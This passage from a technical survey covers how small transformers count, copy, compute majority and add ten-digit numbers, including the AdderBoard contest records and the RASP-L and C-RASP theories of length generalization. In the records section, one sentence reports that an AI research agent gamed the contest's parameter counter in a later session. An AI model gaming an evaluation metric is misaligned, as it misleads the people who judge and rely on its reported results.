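In "aaba" this is 0.23 for "a" and 0.32 for "b". With an alphabet of 32, the hidden unit multiplies this value by 31 and adds 1, which gives 8.1 for "a" and 11.0 for "b". The output layer then assigns a count to each possible result. This is the RASP histogram with ordinary softmax scores instead of very large ones.

Relation-based counting fails if the network uses softmax and has no start token. The attention weights always add up to one, so a signal that every token carries produces the same output whatever the count. Inventory-based counting still works in that setting with one head, so the two heads in the RASP program are sufficient but not necessary.

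Behrens and colleagues trained networks five times for each combination of 14 vector widths and 14 hidden-layer sizes, from 1 to 128. With a start token, the trained networks got close to 100% accuracy with a single hidden unit once the vectors had more than 32 entries. With softmax and no start token, they also needed more than about 32 hidden units. Both results match the predictions from the constructions.

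The trained weights differed from the constructed ones. The relation-based construction gives matching tokens more attention than the rest, but a trained network with two hidden units and 99.9% accuracy gave them less. In that network, the weight on the start token should therefore rise with the count, whereas in the construction it falls. The MLP layer still took the count from the start token, as in the construction. In one trained inventory-based network, each position put a weight of about 0.16 on itself and 0.09 on each other position, while the construction uses 0.10 throughout. When the researchers fed its MLP layer artificial mixtures of three tokens, the predicted count depended mainly on the share of the position's own token.

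Some networks were large enough for either mechanism, and it is unclear which one they used or whether they mixed the two. Training never found one of the constructions, which uses a start token and hand-set weights to solve the task with vectors of only four entries. This construction needs very precise arithmetic, which may make it hard to learn.

### Vocabulary size and vector width

At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a d-dimensional space, so the inventory-based construction needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the vocabulary size m is larger than d. In their main task, the transformer must count how often the last token occurs in the input.

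If the vocabulary size m is at least twice the embedding dimension d, some pair of token vectors (of length 1) must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). For d = 64 this minimum is 0.089, so 50 copies of one token can change the count of the other by 4.4. Relation-based counting avoids most of this interference and works with d only a little above log m. But attention then gives 1/c for a count of c, and an MLP layer that converts this to c needs hidden units in proportion to the input length. The networks of Behrens and colleagues need only one hidden unit because they have a separate output for each possible count instead of outputting c as a number.

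For short inputs, d can be smaller than m. Counts are whole numbers, so a network can round away a small amount of interference. Behrens and colleagues built an exact counter for 32 tokens and inputs of length 10 using vectors with 12 entries.

Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with vectors of 16, 32 and 64 entries on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens and inputs of 50 to 200. As the vocabulary grew, the error (relative to the expected count) rose until the networks did no better than always guessing the average. With wider vectors, more layers or more heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. The paper's summary describes a sharp transition where the vector size equals the vocabulary size (d = m), but its results section describes a steady decline in accuracy. All the networks trained for 3,000 steps, and each token appears less often when the vocabulary is larger, so part of the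 decline may be due to too little training.

They also proved that a network of any depth with bounded weights must miscount when the vocabulary is large enough relative to the network's width. The proof needs two token vectors that lie close together, and its bound on their distance is informative only if the vocabulary size m is greater than 2^d, where d is the width. For d = 16 that means more than 65,536 tokens, so the theorem can't explain failures with a vocabulary of 512.

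A stronger result concerns a harder task, finding the count of the most frequent token. When no token repeats within either half of the input, the highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. To tell these cases apart, a one-layer network has to pass enough information about the first half through its attention heads. Therefore, however large the weights are, the vector width times the number of heads times the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the smaller of m and n.

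Small pretrained language models miscount too. Yehudai and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer counting questions immediately, using lists of up to 30 items. All four made more errors on longer lists. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The lists had at most eight different items, so crowded vectors are probably not the main cause of the errors.

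### Short programs, but only at familiar lengths

A network can be highly accurate on familiar inputs without having learned the general program. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, flip them (swap every a and b) or reverse them. The training set had 28,000 pairs, with lengths of 21 to 30 in some runs and 31 to 40 in others. All three tasks have RASP programs of one or two layers.

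Once inputs were longer than those in training, almost every answer was wrong. In copying and flipping, the tokens produced were usually correct, but the output stopped too early. To test whether the end-of-sequence token was the cause, the researchers trained other networks to fill every output up to 70 tokens with visible padding. These networks switched to padding too early instead. They had apparently learned where an answer normally ends as well as how to produce it. Networks trained only on copying or only on flipping mostly handled shorter inputs correctly.

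Networks trained to reverse strings did worse, producing wrong tokens from the beginning on longer inputs and making errors on shorter ones too. However, Zavoral and colleagues used one layer for this task, and the RASP program needs two. A one-layer network can apparently learn to reverse strings within a narrow range of lengths without a general way to find the length.

The programs for copying and flipping are not quite comparable to the trained networks either. They process each token in place, without attention. The trained networks generated their answers one token at a time, so they also had to track their position in the input and determine when to stop.

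### Does gradient descent fail to learn majority?

Majority (whether most bits are 1) needs only one head that averages the bits and an MLP layer that compares the result with 1/2. Altabaa and colleagues found that trained transformers learn it, even for longer strings. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered a majority program from a small trained network in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Yet according to a theorem by Chen and colleagues, gradient descent can't learn majority with a transformer or any other differentiable model.

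The two sides are talking about different problems:

| | The theorem | The trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that count | A hidden subset of k out of d bits, with k proportional to d | All of them |
| Data | Random strings, with a number of examples polynomial or exponential in d | Ordinary training samples, such as strings of 8 to 32 bits |
| Training | A polynomial number of steps with an altered gradient | Ordinary gradient-based training |
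| Result | Squared error close to 1, as bad as always answering 0 | High accuracy, including on longer strings |

The results don't conflict, because the learner in the theorem has to discover which bits count and the trained transformers did not. The altered gradient also matters because, as Chen and colleagues define it, the learner receives the average gradient over all possible subsets whenever the true gradient is too far from that average. The learner therefore loses the true gradient exactly when it carries the most information about the subset.

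There is also a problem with the theorem itself. Its proof treats the majorities of two different subsets as uncorrelated. This is true of parities, but two sets of 50 bits that share 49 of them nearly always have the same majority. Suppose that half of the bits count. For large d, the majority of all the bits then agrees with the hidden majority about 75% of the time. A model that outputs +1/2 or −1/2 according to the overall majority has a squared error of

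0.75 × (1/2)² + 0.25 × (3/2)² = 0.75

It achieves this without any information about the subset, but according to the theorem the error must approach 1, so the theorem can't be correct as stated.

The hidden subset is also fairly easy to find, because each of its bits is correlated with the answer. With bits and answers written as ±1, that correlation is about √(2/(πk)), while every other bit has a correlation of 0. For k = 50 the difference is 0.11, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. In the parity of two or more bits, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so a learner can't find the subset this way.

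## Ten-digit addition: the smallest hand-set and trained transformers

An adder is easy to set by hand, yet the interpreter trained for the @austegard.com rebuild kept getting addition wrong. In early 2026, a public contest called AdderBoard began collecting hand-set and trained transformers that add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the machine learning researcher who maintains it, had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do this. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters (individual weights) and Codex's had 1,644. Other people soon produced much smaller ones.

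### The rules

An entry must give the exact sum for at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. The checking script also tests 10 edge cases, such as long chains of carries, so a perfect score is 10,010.

To count as a transformer, the network needs at least one self-attention layer and must write the answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input. The code around it has to be generic, meaning that the same code could run a different task if someone swapped in other weights. Entrants can choose the input format, including writing the digits in reverse.

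The parameter count includes only unique values, so a matrix the network uses in three places counts once. It includes learned positional encodings but not fixed ones.

Hand-coded and trained entries have separate leaderboards. The training algorithm must be a general one that would work with any model and dataset.

### One adder, step by step

*MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, by N8python, gives all the weights of a hand-set network that uses the design of Qwen3, an earlier relative of the Qwen3.5 models. The network is much larger than the record holders, but its designer did little to compress it, so every step of the addition can be read from the weights. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and its vectors have five entries.

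The 24-token input consists of a zero, the first number's ten digits, two zeros, the second number's ten digits and a final zero. Both numbers and the answer start with the ones digit. To write each digit of the answer, the network needs the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous column.

The fixed format puts these digits at fixed distances. Counting back from the latest token, the current column's digits are always 22 and 10 tokens away, and the previous column's are 23 and 11 away. The heads find them with a rotary positional encoding, which turns every query and key by an angle proportional to its position, here one radian per token. The score then depends only on the distance between the two tokens. For the head that attends 23 tokens back, the score of a key at distance d is

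score ≈ 362 · cos(d − 23.07)

Among whole-number distances, this score is highest at d = 23. A full turn takes about 6.28 tokens, so distances 17 and 4, which are about one and three turns from 23, also fall near a peak. Each scores 7.7 less than distance 23, so softmax gives each under 0.05% of the weight. Centering the peak at exactly 23 would have been worse, because distance 4 would then score only about 4 less than distance 23.

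The two heads in the first layer add up the previous column's digits. Call this sum S, and call the digit that the network has just written c. If the previous column produced no carry, c is S or S + 1, depending on whether a carry came in. If it did produce one, c is 10 lower. S − c is therefore −1 or 0 without a carry, and 9 or 10 with one. Two hidden units in the MLP layer convert this to 0 or 1:

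carry = ReLU(S − c) − ReLU(S − c − 1)

This is the on/off switch from LM², made of two hinge functions, each flat up to some point and then rising steadily. Qwen3 uses SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, so N8python multiplies the inputs by 30 to make the bends sharp. The network doesn't have to trace a chain of carries, because the last digit it wrote already reflects the earlier columns.

The second layer's heads add up the current column's digits, and its MLP layer adds the carry to get a total v. Two more hinges subtract 10 if necessary:

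u = v − 10 · [ReLU(v − 9) − ReLU(v − 10)]

Finally, the output matrix has to turn the number u into a score for each possible digit t. Apart from small corrections, the score is

2tu − t²

This is the parabola from Percepta's memory lookup, so the highest score goes to t = u.

For 47 + 85, the network writes 2, 3, 1 and then zeros:

| Column | S (previous column) | c (just written) | S − c | Carry | Current digits | Total v | Digit written |
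|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 + 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 + 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 12 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer normalization, which Tracr and ALTA leave out, causes little trouble here. Every token's vector starts with the constant 100 in its first entry and a digit of at most 9 in its second, so normalization rescales every token by almost the same factor.

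Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)* fits this kind of circuit into one layer with four heads, four hidden units and 22 counted parameters. One layer is enough because the network can detect the outgoing carry without first computing the incoming one. If T is the sum of the current column's digits, then T + (S − c)/10 is at least 9.9 when the column overflows and at most 9 otherwise. Two hinges can separate those cases while two others compute the incoming carry.

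These circuits work only for the format they were designed for. With longer numbers, the digits would be at different distances, and Arch222 states that the weights don't support more than ten digits.

### A different algorithm in 36 parameters

In late February, the contestant alexlitz held the hand-coded record with a network that computes the sum as a single number instead of adding column by column, and writes the highest digit first. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, alexlitz explains that the first layer works out each digit's place value using ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With a slope of log 10, attention falls tenfold with each token, which produces the powers of ten. The second layer adds up the digits times their place values and subtracts the part of the answer already written. The network then picks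 the largest digit that fits into the remainder.

This puts the whole sum into a single number, which takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven, so the network needs 64-bit arithmetic.

### The records

The table gives the smallest networks at several points in 2026. The February figures come from *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, a discussion that ks2048 (2026) started about the contest.

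| | Hand-coded | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| First models | – | 6,080 and 1,644 |
| Late February | 36 | 311 |
| The board in April | 10 | 62 |
| Published elsewhere | 5 (October) | 57 (March) |

Zarechnev (2026) trained the 57-parameter network and wrote it up in *MicroAdder* with Claude as co-author. The network got all 10,010 test sums right. The April copy of the board still lists Zarechnev's earlier 67-parameter version.

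An AI research agent designed the 5-parameter network. Ganesan (2026, *Infinity Machine*) reports that it too passed all 10,010 tests, and that the agent's work on the problem cost about $4 in model usage. Ganesan gives the previous best as 6 parameters, a disputed figure, or 10 under strict counting. In a later session the agent gamed the parameter counter, so counts this low need to be checked for anything the counter missed.

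### How trained adders shrank

Much of the reduction came from giving the network fewer independent numbers to learn. Low-rank factorisation replaces a matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 7 × 14 matrix has 98 entries, while a 7 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 14 matrix have 63 in total. Weight tying uses the same matrix in several places. In the board's 62-parameter model, keys and values share a matrix, and the attention output uses the transpose of the query matrix.

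Zarechnev used weight tying most extensively. One 2 × 5 matrix produces the attention values, serves as the second half of the MLP layer, and helps turn the final vector into digit scores.

The digits can also be represented with few parameters. A table with two numbers for each of ten digits has 20, but Zarechnev placed the digits at even intervals along a circular arc, which takes only three (the radius, the starting angle and the step). In the trained model, the arc covers 69 degrees, with 7.7 degrees between neighbouring digits. The model uses the same arc to choose the output digit. The final vector has the largest dot product with the digit whose angle is closest to its own. A cosine is almost a parabola near its peak, so this works much like the output of the hand-set adder.

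The training data also mattered. A carry passes through a column unchanged only if the two digits add to 9, which happens one time in ten, so long chains of carries are very rare in random sums. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and gradually reduced that share to zero. The numbers also started short and grew longer. With this training, all three random seeds succeeded for a 74-parameter model, whereas about one in ten had succeeded earlier for a similar model. For the 57-parameter version, Zarechnev lists only one seed known to work. That run took 60,000 steps, about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the network suddenly began to get whole sums right around step 44,000.

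The effects of these parameter reductions were hard to predict. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the network cut accuracy to 61.5% in a 170-parameter model but did not reduce it in the 74-parameter model.

### What the gap measures

The trained network has 57 parameters, while the hand-coded networks known at the time had 36 to 40. Zarechnev attributes the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. The same trained network is 1.43 times as large as a 40-parameter hand-coded network, 5.7 times as large as the board's 10-parameter entry, and 11.4 times as large as Ganesan's 5-parameter network.

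The counting rules have a large effect on these numbers. Only 167 of N8python's 343 weights are non-zero. The alexlitz network has 95 non-zero weights, or 36 if identity matrices and repeated values don't count, and alexlitz estimates that other defensible conventions would reduce the count to about 12. A further version, *TinyAdder*, gets to 9 by generating some values from a simple number sequence, which is "pushing the rules" according to its own description.

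Excluding fixed values also lowers the parameter counts of trained entries. Zarechnev's count of 57 excludes four constants in the positional encoding and six position values frozen at zero. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Under that rule, these ten numbers would raise the count to 67 if the submitted file stored them.

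The leaderboards for hand-set and trained models aren't independent. Zarechnev saved 11 parameters by taking an idea from a hand-coded 40-parameter model: queries and keys share a matrix, and a single learned angle rotates one against the other. Other savings came from inspecting larger trained models. For example, when one learned to represent digits as points on a nearly circular ellipse, Zarechnev fixed the shape as a circle in the next. The final run started from random weights, but people and AI agents had already built much knowledge about addition into the architecture. The trained record is therefore the smallest design that anyone has trained successfully, after a long search over designs.

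A fairer comparison would use the same architecture for hand-set and trained weights. ks2048 asked whether anyone had tried training the 36-parameter design. alexlitz replied that the network needs 64-bit numbers, so gradient descent probably wouldn't find it, and said elsewhere that its very large output scores would make training unstable. Those reasons are plausible, but alexlitz doesn't report an attempt and the board doesn't list one. The one-layer circuits in the style of Arch222 would be a better test because they don't have to store the whole sum in one number.

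Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Its network replaces attention with a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring positions). A hand-set version should need only about ten parameters. The weights 0.01, 0.1 and 1 combine three neighbouring columns, and a few ReLU units extract the digit and the carry. Liu expected this version to be 99.5% accurate, failing only when a carry runs through several columns. That figure fits single digits, but accuracy on whole ten-digit sums, the measure used on the board, works out at about 96%.

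Training needed 181 parameters, partly because ReLU units can get stuck at zero. But the learned weights for neighbouring columns were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, as in the construction. Here the extra parameters seem to have helped training reach a solution similar to the constructed one.

### How trained transformers carry

Zarechnev also looked at how the trained networks add. According to the interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, attention in the 67-parameter model splits about evenly between two digits and averages their vectors. The height of the averaged point on the arc reflects the digits' sum, and two hidden units detect whether that sum is at least 10. This resembles the hand-set circuit, which also attends to two digits and uses a pair of units as a threshold.

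This can't be the whole mechanism, though. If a column sums to 9 and a carry comes in, the column produces a carry even though its own digits don't reach 10. About 35% of random ten-digit sums contain such a column, and the network gets them right. It may also use the digit it has just written, as N8python's circuit does.

*MicroAdder* is inconsistent about whether a one-layer network can pass carries along through its earlier outputs. It first says that such a network can't and must work carries out from the input digits, but later says that the 57-parameter model does pass them along this way. N8python's and Arch222's circuits show that this is possible when the lowest digit comes first. Zarechnev's evidence comes mostly from reading weights and activations. A direct test would be to swap the last written digit for another and check whether the next digit changes.

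Other researchers have studied somewhat larger trained adders. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer model handles each digit of the answer in a separate stream, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks five-digit addition into similar parts: adding a pair of digits, producing a carry and using one. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a model that writes the lowest digit first attends mainly to the two digits it is adding and somewhat less to the preceding two, the same four digits that N8python's heads fetch. *Position Coupling* (2024), which gives matching digits the same position label, reports that attention in its hand-constructed adder closely resembles attention in trained ones.

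Attention patterns can also differ a lot between models that add equally well. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer models that add two-digit numbers correctly. In the ordinary model, attention is spread widely with no obvious pattern. The other was trained to use few connections. Its first layer attends to the digits to be added, and its second attends to the carry only when there is one. Addition that resembles a hand construction may therefore depend on training that favors few connections. The contest's tiny model sizes have a similar effect because they leave little room for other methods.

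The model in MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* learns single carries first, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest in its training range. A network that learned N8python's rule should improve on every length at once, because the rule never goes back more than one column. This order also suggests a mechanism that checks several columns of the input. However, longer chains are rarer in the data, which could produce the same order.

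The evidence is mixed on how large language models add, a skill they learn alongside everything else. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that pretrained models rely on many rules of thumb tied to ranges of input values, with no circuit dedicated to carries. By contrast, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses to work out what month comes six months after August. The module represents numbers as points on circles. Llama learned this representation in training, whereas Zarechnev chose a circular arc for the digits in advance.

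## Short programs as a predictor of what transformers learn

Hand-set weights exist for both majority and parity, but ordinary training finds a rule that works on longer strings only for majority. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict such outcomes before training anything. They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

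- One transformer, with a single setting of its weights, can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

The conjecture is based on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its data. It includes the third condition because a wrong program may be shorter than the right one. For instance, if every example in a counting task has the same length, a network can fit the data by stopping after a fixed number of tokens. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on such data, the networks didn't generalize at all.

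The conjecture is about behaviour only. It doesn't say that the trained weights resemble compiled ones.

### What RASP-L forbids

Program length in plain RASP would predict that transformers learn more tasks than they do. Plain RASP allows any function of a single value and any arithmetic on positions, so it has short programs for tasks that transformers can represent but rarely learn. RASP-L rules out most of these operations.

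Values must be whole numbers that fit in eight bits. An MLP layer can memorise a function with so few possible inputs.

RASP-L has stricter rules for positions. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't add positions, halve them or turn a token into a position. This is because an encoding learned on 20 tokens may support halving for those 20 positions but not for 50. Weiss and colleagues' reversal program computes `length - indices - 1`, so it isn't a valid RASP-L program.

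The same rules apply to counts, because a programmer could otherwise get around them by counting all the tokens so far, which gives the current position. RASP-L even forbids comparing the results of two separate counts.

The language has one addition. Attention can return the smallest or largest selected value as well as the average. With this, sorting takes one line:

```
next = kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
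```

`kqv` combines `select` and `aggregate`. Here it selects every token so far that is greater than the current one, and returns the smallest of them. If the input is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the model has just written 4, the greater tokens are 12 and 7, so it writes 7. The program needs no counts or positions because the model writes its answer one token at a time.

### Seven tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks for which they had short RASP-L programs and three for which they had none. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

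| Task | RASP-L program | Longest training input | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a to b | Short | 60 | Near-perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token | Short | 10 | About 50% correct at 60 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | Short | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Short | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy, only two different tokens | None found | Various | Failure |
| Add two numbers | None found | Various | No better than chance 5 tokens beyond training |
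| Parity | None found | Various | No better than chance 5 tokens beyond training |

The two copying tasks show the effect of the rules about positions. If no token repeats, the model can find its last output token in the input and copy the one after it. If tokens repeat, it has to keep track of its place by position. Transformers also generalized on addition and parity after a change to the input format or an added scratchpad made short programs possible for those tasks.

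For counting, they also checked whether the models followed the program by replacing the partial answer with random numbers and looking at what the models wrote next. The models almost always wrote the starting number first and then one more than the latest token, as the program would. The models were less reliable at stopping. Those trained on short sequences often missed the end point or stopped too soon, much like the copying networks of Zavoral and colleagues.

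Another experiment compared program length with a different measure of simplicity, the degree of a polynomial. The task was to say whether 20 bits were all 1s, and in the training data the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data ignores those five bits. The RASP-L program is one line that checks for a 0 anywhere, and ignoring the last five bits would make it longer. The transformer was right every time when tested on strings with a 0 among the last five bits.

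These results have two weaknesses. Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. The language is not fully formal, and the programs written in it don't always follow its rules. For example, the program for majority compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s, which are two separate counts.

### C-RASP and a theorem

In C-RASP, comparing counts is a basic operation. A C-RASP program computes a true/false value or a count at every position. The operation that collects information from other positions is

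count of P at i = number of positions j ≤ i where P is true

A program can add and subtract counts, compare them, choose between them depending on a condition, and combine true/false values with "and" and "not". It can't multiply two counts or take remainders. It accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. This program checks whether brackets match:

```
open   = count("(")
close  = count(")")
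bad    = open < close
accept = (open == close) and (count(bad) == 0)
```

On "())(", `open` is 1, 1, 1, 2 and `close` is 0, 1, 2, 2. The final counts are equal, but the program rejects the string because `bad` was true at the third position. Comparing counts suits attention because a head that attends evenly to i positions returns each count divided by i, and dividing both by i doesn't change which is larger.

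In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended C-RASP with local positional relations, which refer to nearby tokens such as the previous one, and periodic ones, which refer to repeating patterns such as even positions. They proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every function that a program in this extended language defines.

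For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n tokens and are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among these, it picks a transformer T whose penalty R(T) is nearly the lowest possible:

R(T) ≤ 1/n + (lowest R that any of them achieves)

The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the rank of the value matrices, and the size of the weights and encodings. It also includes the squared attention scores that come from positions alone, which discourages accidental attention between tokens too far apart to have appeared together in training. It does not include width. By the theorem, once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer the learner picks by fitting inputs up to length n/2 is correct on all inputs up to length n.

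The proof works by elimination. As long as the penalty stays below a fixed limit, the learner can choose among only finitely many algorithms, even though the networks that run them may get wider. Every wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms are left.

Unlike this learner, gradient descent uses only a sample of the inputs, and it may never reach a perfect fit or the lowest penalty. Standard training also doesn't penalise positional attention scores, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep that term small in wide networks. The learner's candidates must use positions in the same way wherever the input starts in the context window, a condition that ordinary training doesn't impose. The theorem doesn't give the size of N₀.

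Because C-RASP has an exact definition, the researchers could also prove that some tasks lie outside it. Suppose Alice holds the first half of a string and Bob the second half. For any function the theorem covers, Alice needs to send only about log n bits for Bob to work out everything the network computes on his half. Checking whether the two halves are identical takes far more bits, because Alice has to describe her whole half. This argument shows that copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers are outside C-RASP, and a separate proof excludes parity.

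To test the predictions, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. They found programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to longer inputs on those 13 languages but not on the other four. Because the training settings were chosen for good performance on lengths below 100, only the results from 101 to 150 are an independent test.

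*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for programs with an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm's results predicted length generalization better than earlier classifications did.

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, which is awkward for copying strings without repeated symbols, since such strings can't be longer than the alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that allows the vocabulary to grow and has a similar guarantee, again for an idealised learner.

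### How long must the training inputs be?

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that N₀ has no computable bound for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. With such a bound, an algorithm could decide whether any two C-RASP programs always agree by comparing them on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this in general.

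They do give a bound for a smaller class, which matches transformers with fixed precision. For this class, the required length grows exponentially with program size in the worst case.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied the same class and asked how the length of the training strings trades off against their number. One of their tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared yet. The answer is always no for strings of fewer than 15 letters, so no number of them is enough to learn the task. About three in a million random 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, compared with about 60% of random 50-letter strings.

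Fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings all behave somewhat like this. As they read a string, they pass through a series of stages and never return to an earlier one. Let C be an upper limit on the number of steps before a trained network and the target function must either have disagreed or agree forever. For training strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of size s, and N examples, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

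1 / (N · a(K)), where a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s

If K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee. With two letters and C = 10, doubling the length K from 10 to 20 raises a(K) from 1/1,024 to about 0.59, which reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond K = 20, extra length helps little, and adding examples is more effective.

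Transformers trained with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, showed the same pattern on three families of tasks. The researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, as the theory assumes. Nobody can yet use the formula to decide how long training data should be, because C depends on the number of values the arithmetic can represent, which is enormous for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Fixed-precision transformers also can't compute majority, although trained transformers generalize on that task.

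### How many examples does a construction need?

In July 2026, *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* gave a bound on the number of examples needed to learn any C-RASP construction. The bound assumes a learner called guess-and-check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network fits all the training data.

Suppose a randomly drawn network computes the right function with probability p. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets N independent examples all right with probability below (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). Once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε, networks that pass every example despite this error rate are rarer than correct networks, so the learner will probably return one that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

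The remaining step is to estimate p from the construction. A large network computes the same function as a small hand-built one if some of its weights take particular values, mostly zeros that keep the other units from interfering, and the rest can be anything. If M weights are constrained and each has Q possible values, p is at least Q^(−M), so about M·ln(Q)/ε examples are enough. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the large network's depth times its width, while bounds based on the total number of parameters grow with depth times width squared.

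The paper's example is the bracket program, which has seven operations and nine variables. For a seven-layer network of width 512 with 8-bit weights, the formula gives about 180 million examples for an error of 1%, even ignoring an unspecified constant. By comparison, Weiss and colleagues trained their counting and sorting networks on 50,000 sequences. The bound covers only test strings drawn from the same distribution as the training strings, and the paper has no experiments.

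### Does a short program make a task easy to learn?

Abbe and colleagues doubt that short programs predict what transformers learn. They accept that a small enough transformer might happen to learn a short program. But they expect a large one with random starting weights to mix many computations together chaotically, at least until one proves useful enough for training to favor it, so a short program may be hard to pick out even if it exists.

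The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because their learner finds a perfect fit by definition. The original conjecture also applies only to networks that have already learned the task at familiar lengths. But Zhou and colleagues also claim that tasks with simpler programs train faster, and the objection applies to that claim. They support it by comparing formats of the same task. For example, transformers learned addition faster when the answer's digits were reversed, which shortens the program.

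The two views differ on whole-string parity. It has no short RASP-L program, but Abbe and colleagues expect some ordinary transformer to learn it at a fixed length by counting the 1s. Zhou and colleagues' transformers couldn't fit the parity training data, while Shaw and colleagues' failed only on longer strings. Program length therefore seems a better guide to performance on longer inputs than to whether a network can learn the task.

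The guess-and-check theories are a partial reply to Abbe and colleagues, because they measure how much of the space of possible weights solves a task. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated this share for one-layer transformers with bounded weights. They also trained such transformers on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them on strings about ten times as long, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

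| Task | Share of weights that are correct on every input of length n | Accuracy at about ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first bit | Constant | 100% |
| Majority | About 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Return bit k, where k is part of the input | About 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Parity | 0 once n is large enough | Not tested |

Returning bit k takes one `select` in plain RASP, but RASP-L forbids this operation because it turns a token into a position. The hand-set solution uses attention scores that form a parabola peaking at k, like Percepta's memory lookup. For the peak to be in the right place for every k, one combination of weights must be within about 1/n² of zero and another within about 1/n, so the share of weight settings that work is about 1/n³. When Zhu and Chiang changed the network so that the error from the first combination no longer grew with length, the share rose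 to about 1/n and accuracy rose to 85.1%.

The share isn't a perfect predictor. With a sinusoidal positional encoding, the share for majority shrinks much faster, like 1/(n³ log n), yet accuracy was 87.5%. Gradient descent doesn't sample weights at random, and Henry and colleagues cite a case outside transformers where gradient descent generalizes better than guess-and-check. Their experiments offer some evidence against the worry about large networks. The amount of data that training required clearly depended on the size of the network needed to express the task, but depended little on the size of the network they trained.

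Another objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Shaw and colleagues' parity networks, for instance, didn't favour the program with fewer ALTA rules. Zhou and colleagues concede that several lines of RASP-L can fit into one transformer layer, and that some of the language's restrictions may look contrived. Predictions based on C-RASP avoid part of the problem because they depend only on whether a program exists, not on its length. The choice of operations still matters. Recognising even-length strings of a's requires periodic relations, so C-RASP predicts success for transformers with positional encodings but gives no such guarantee for transformers without them.

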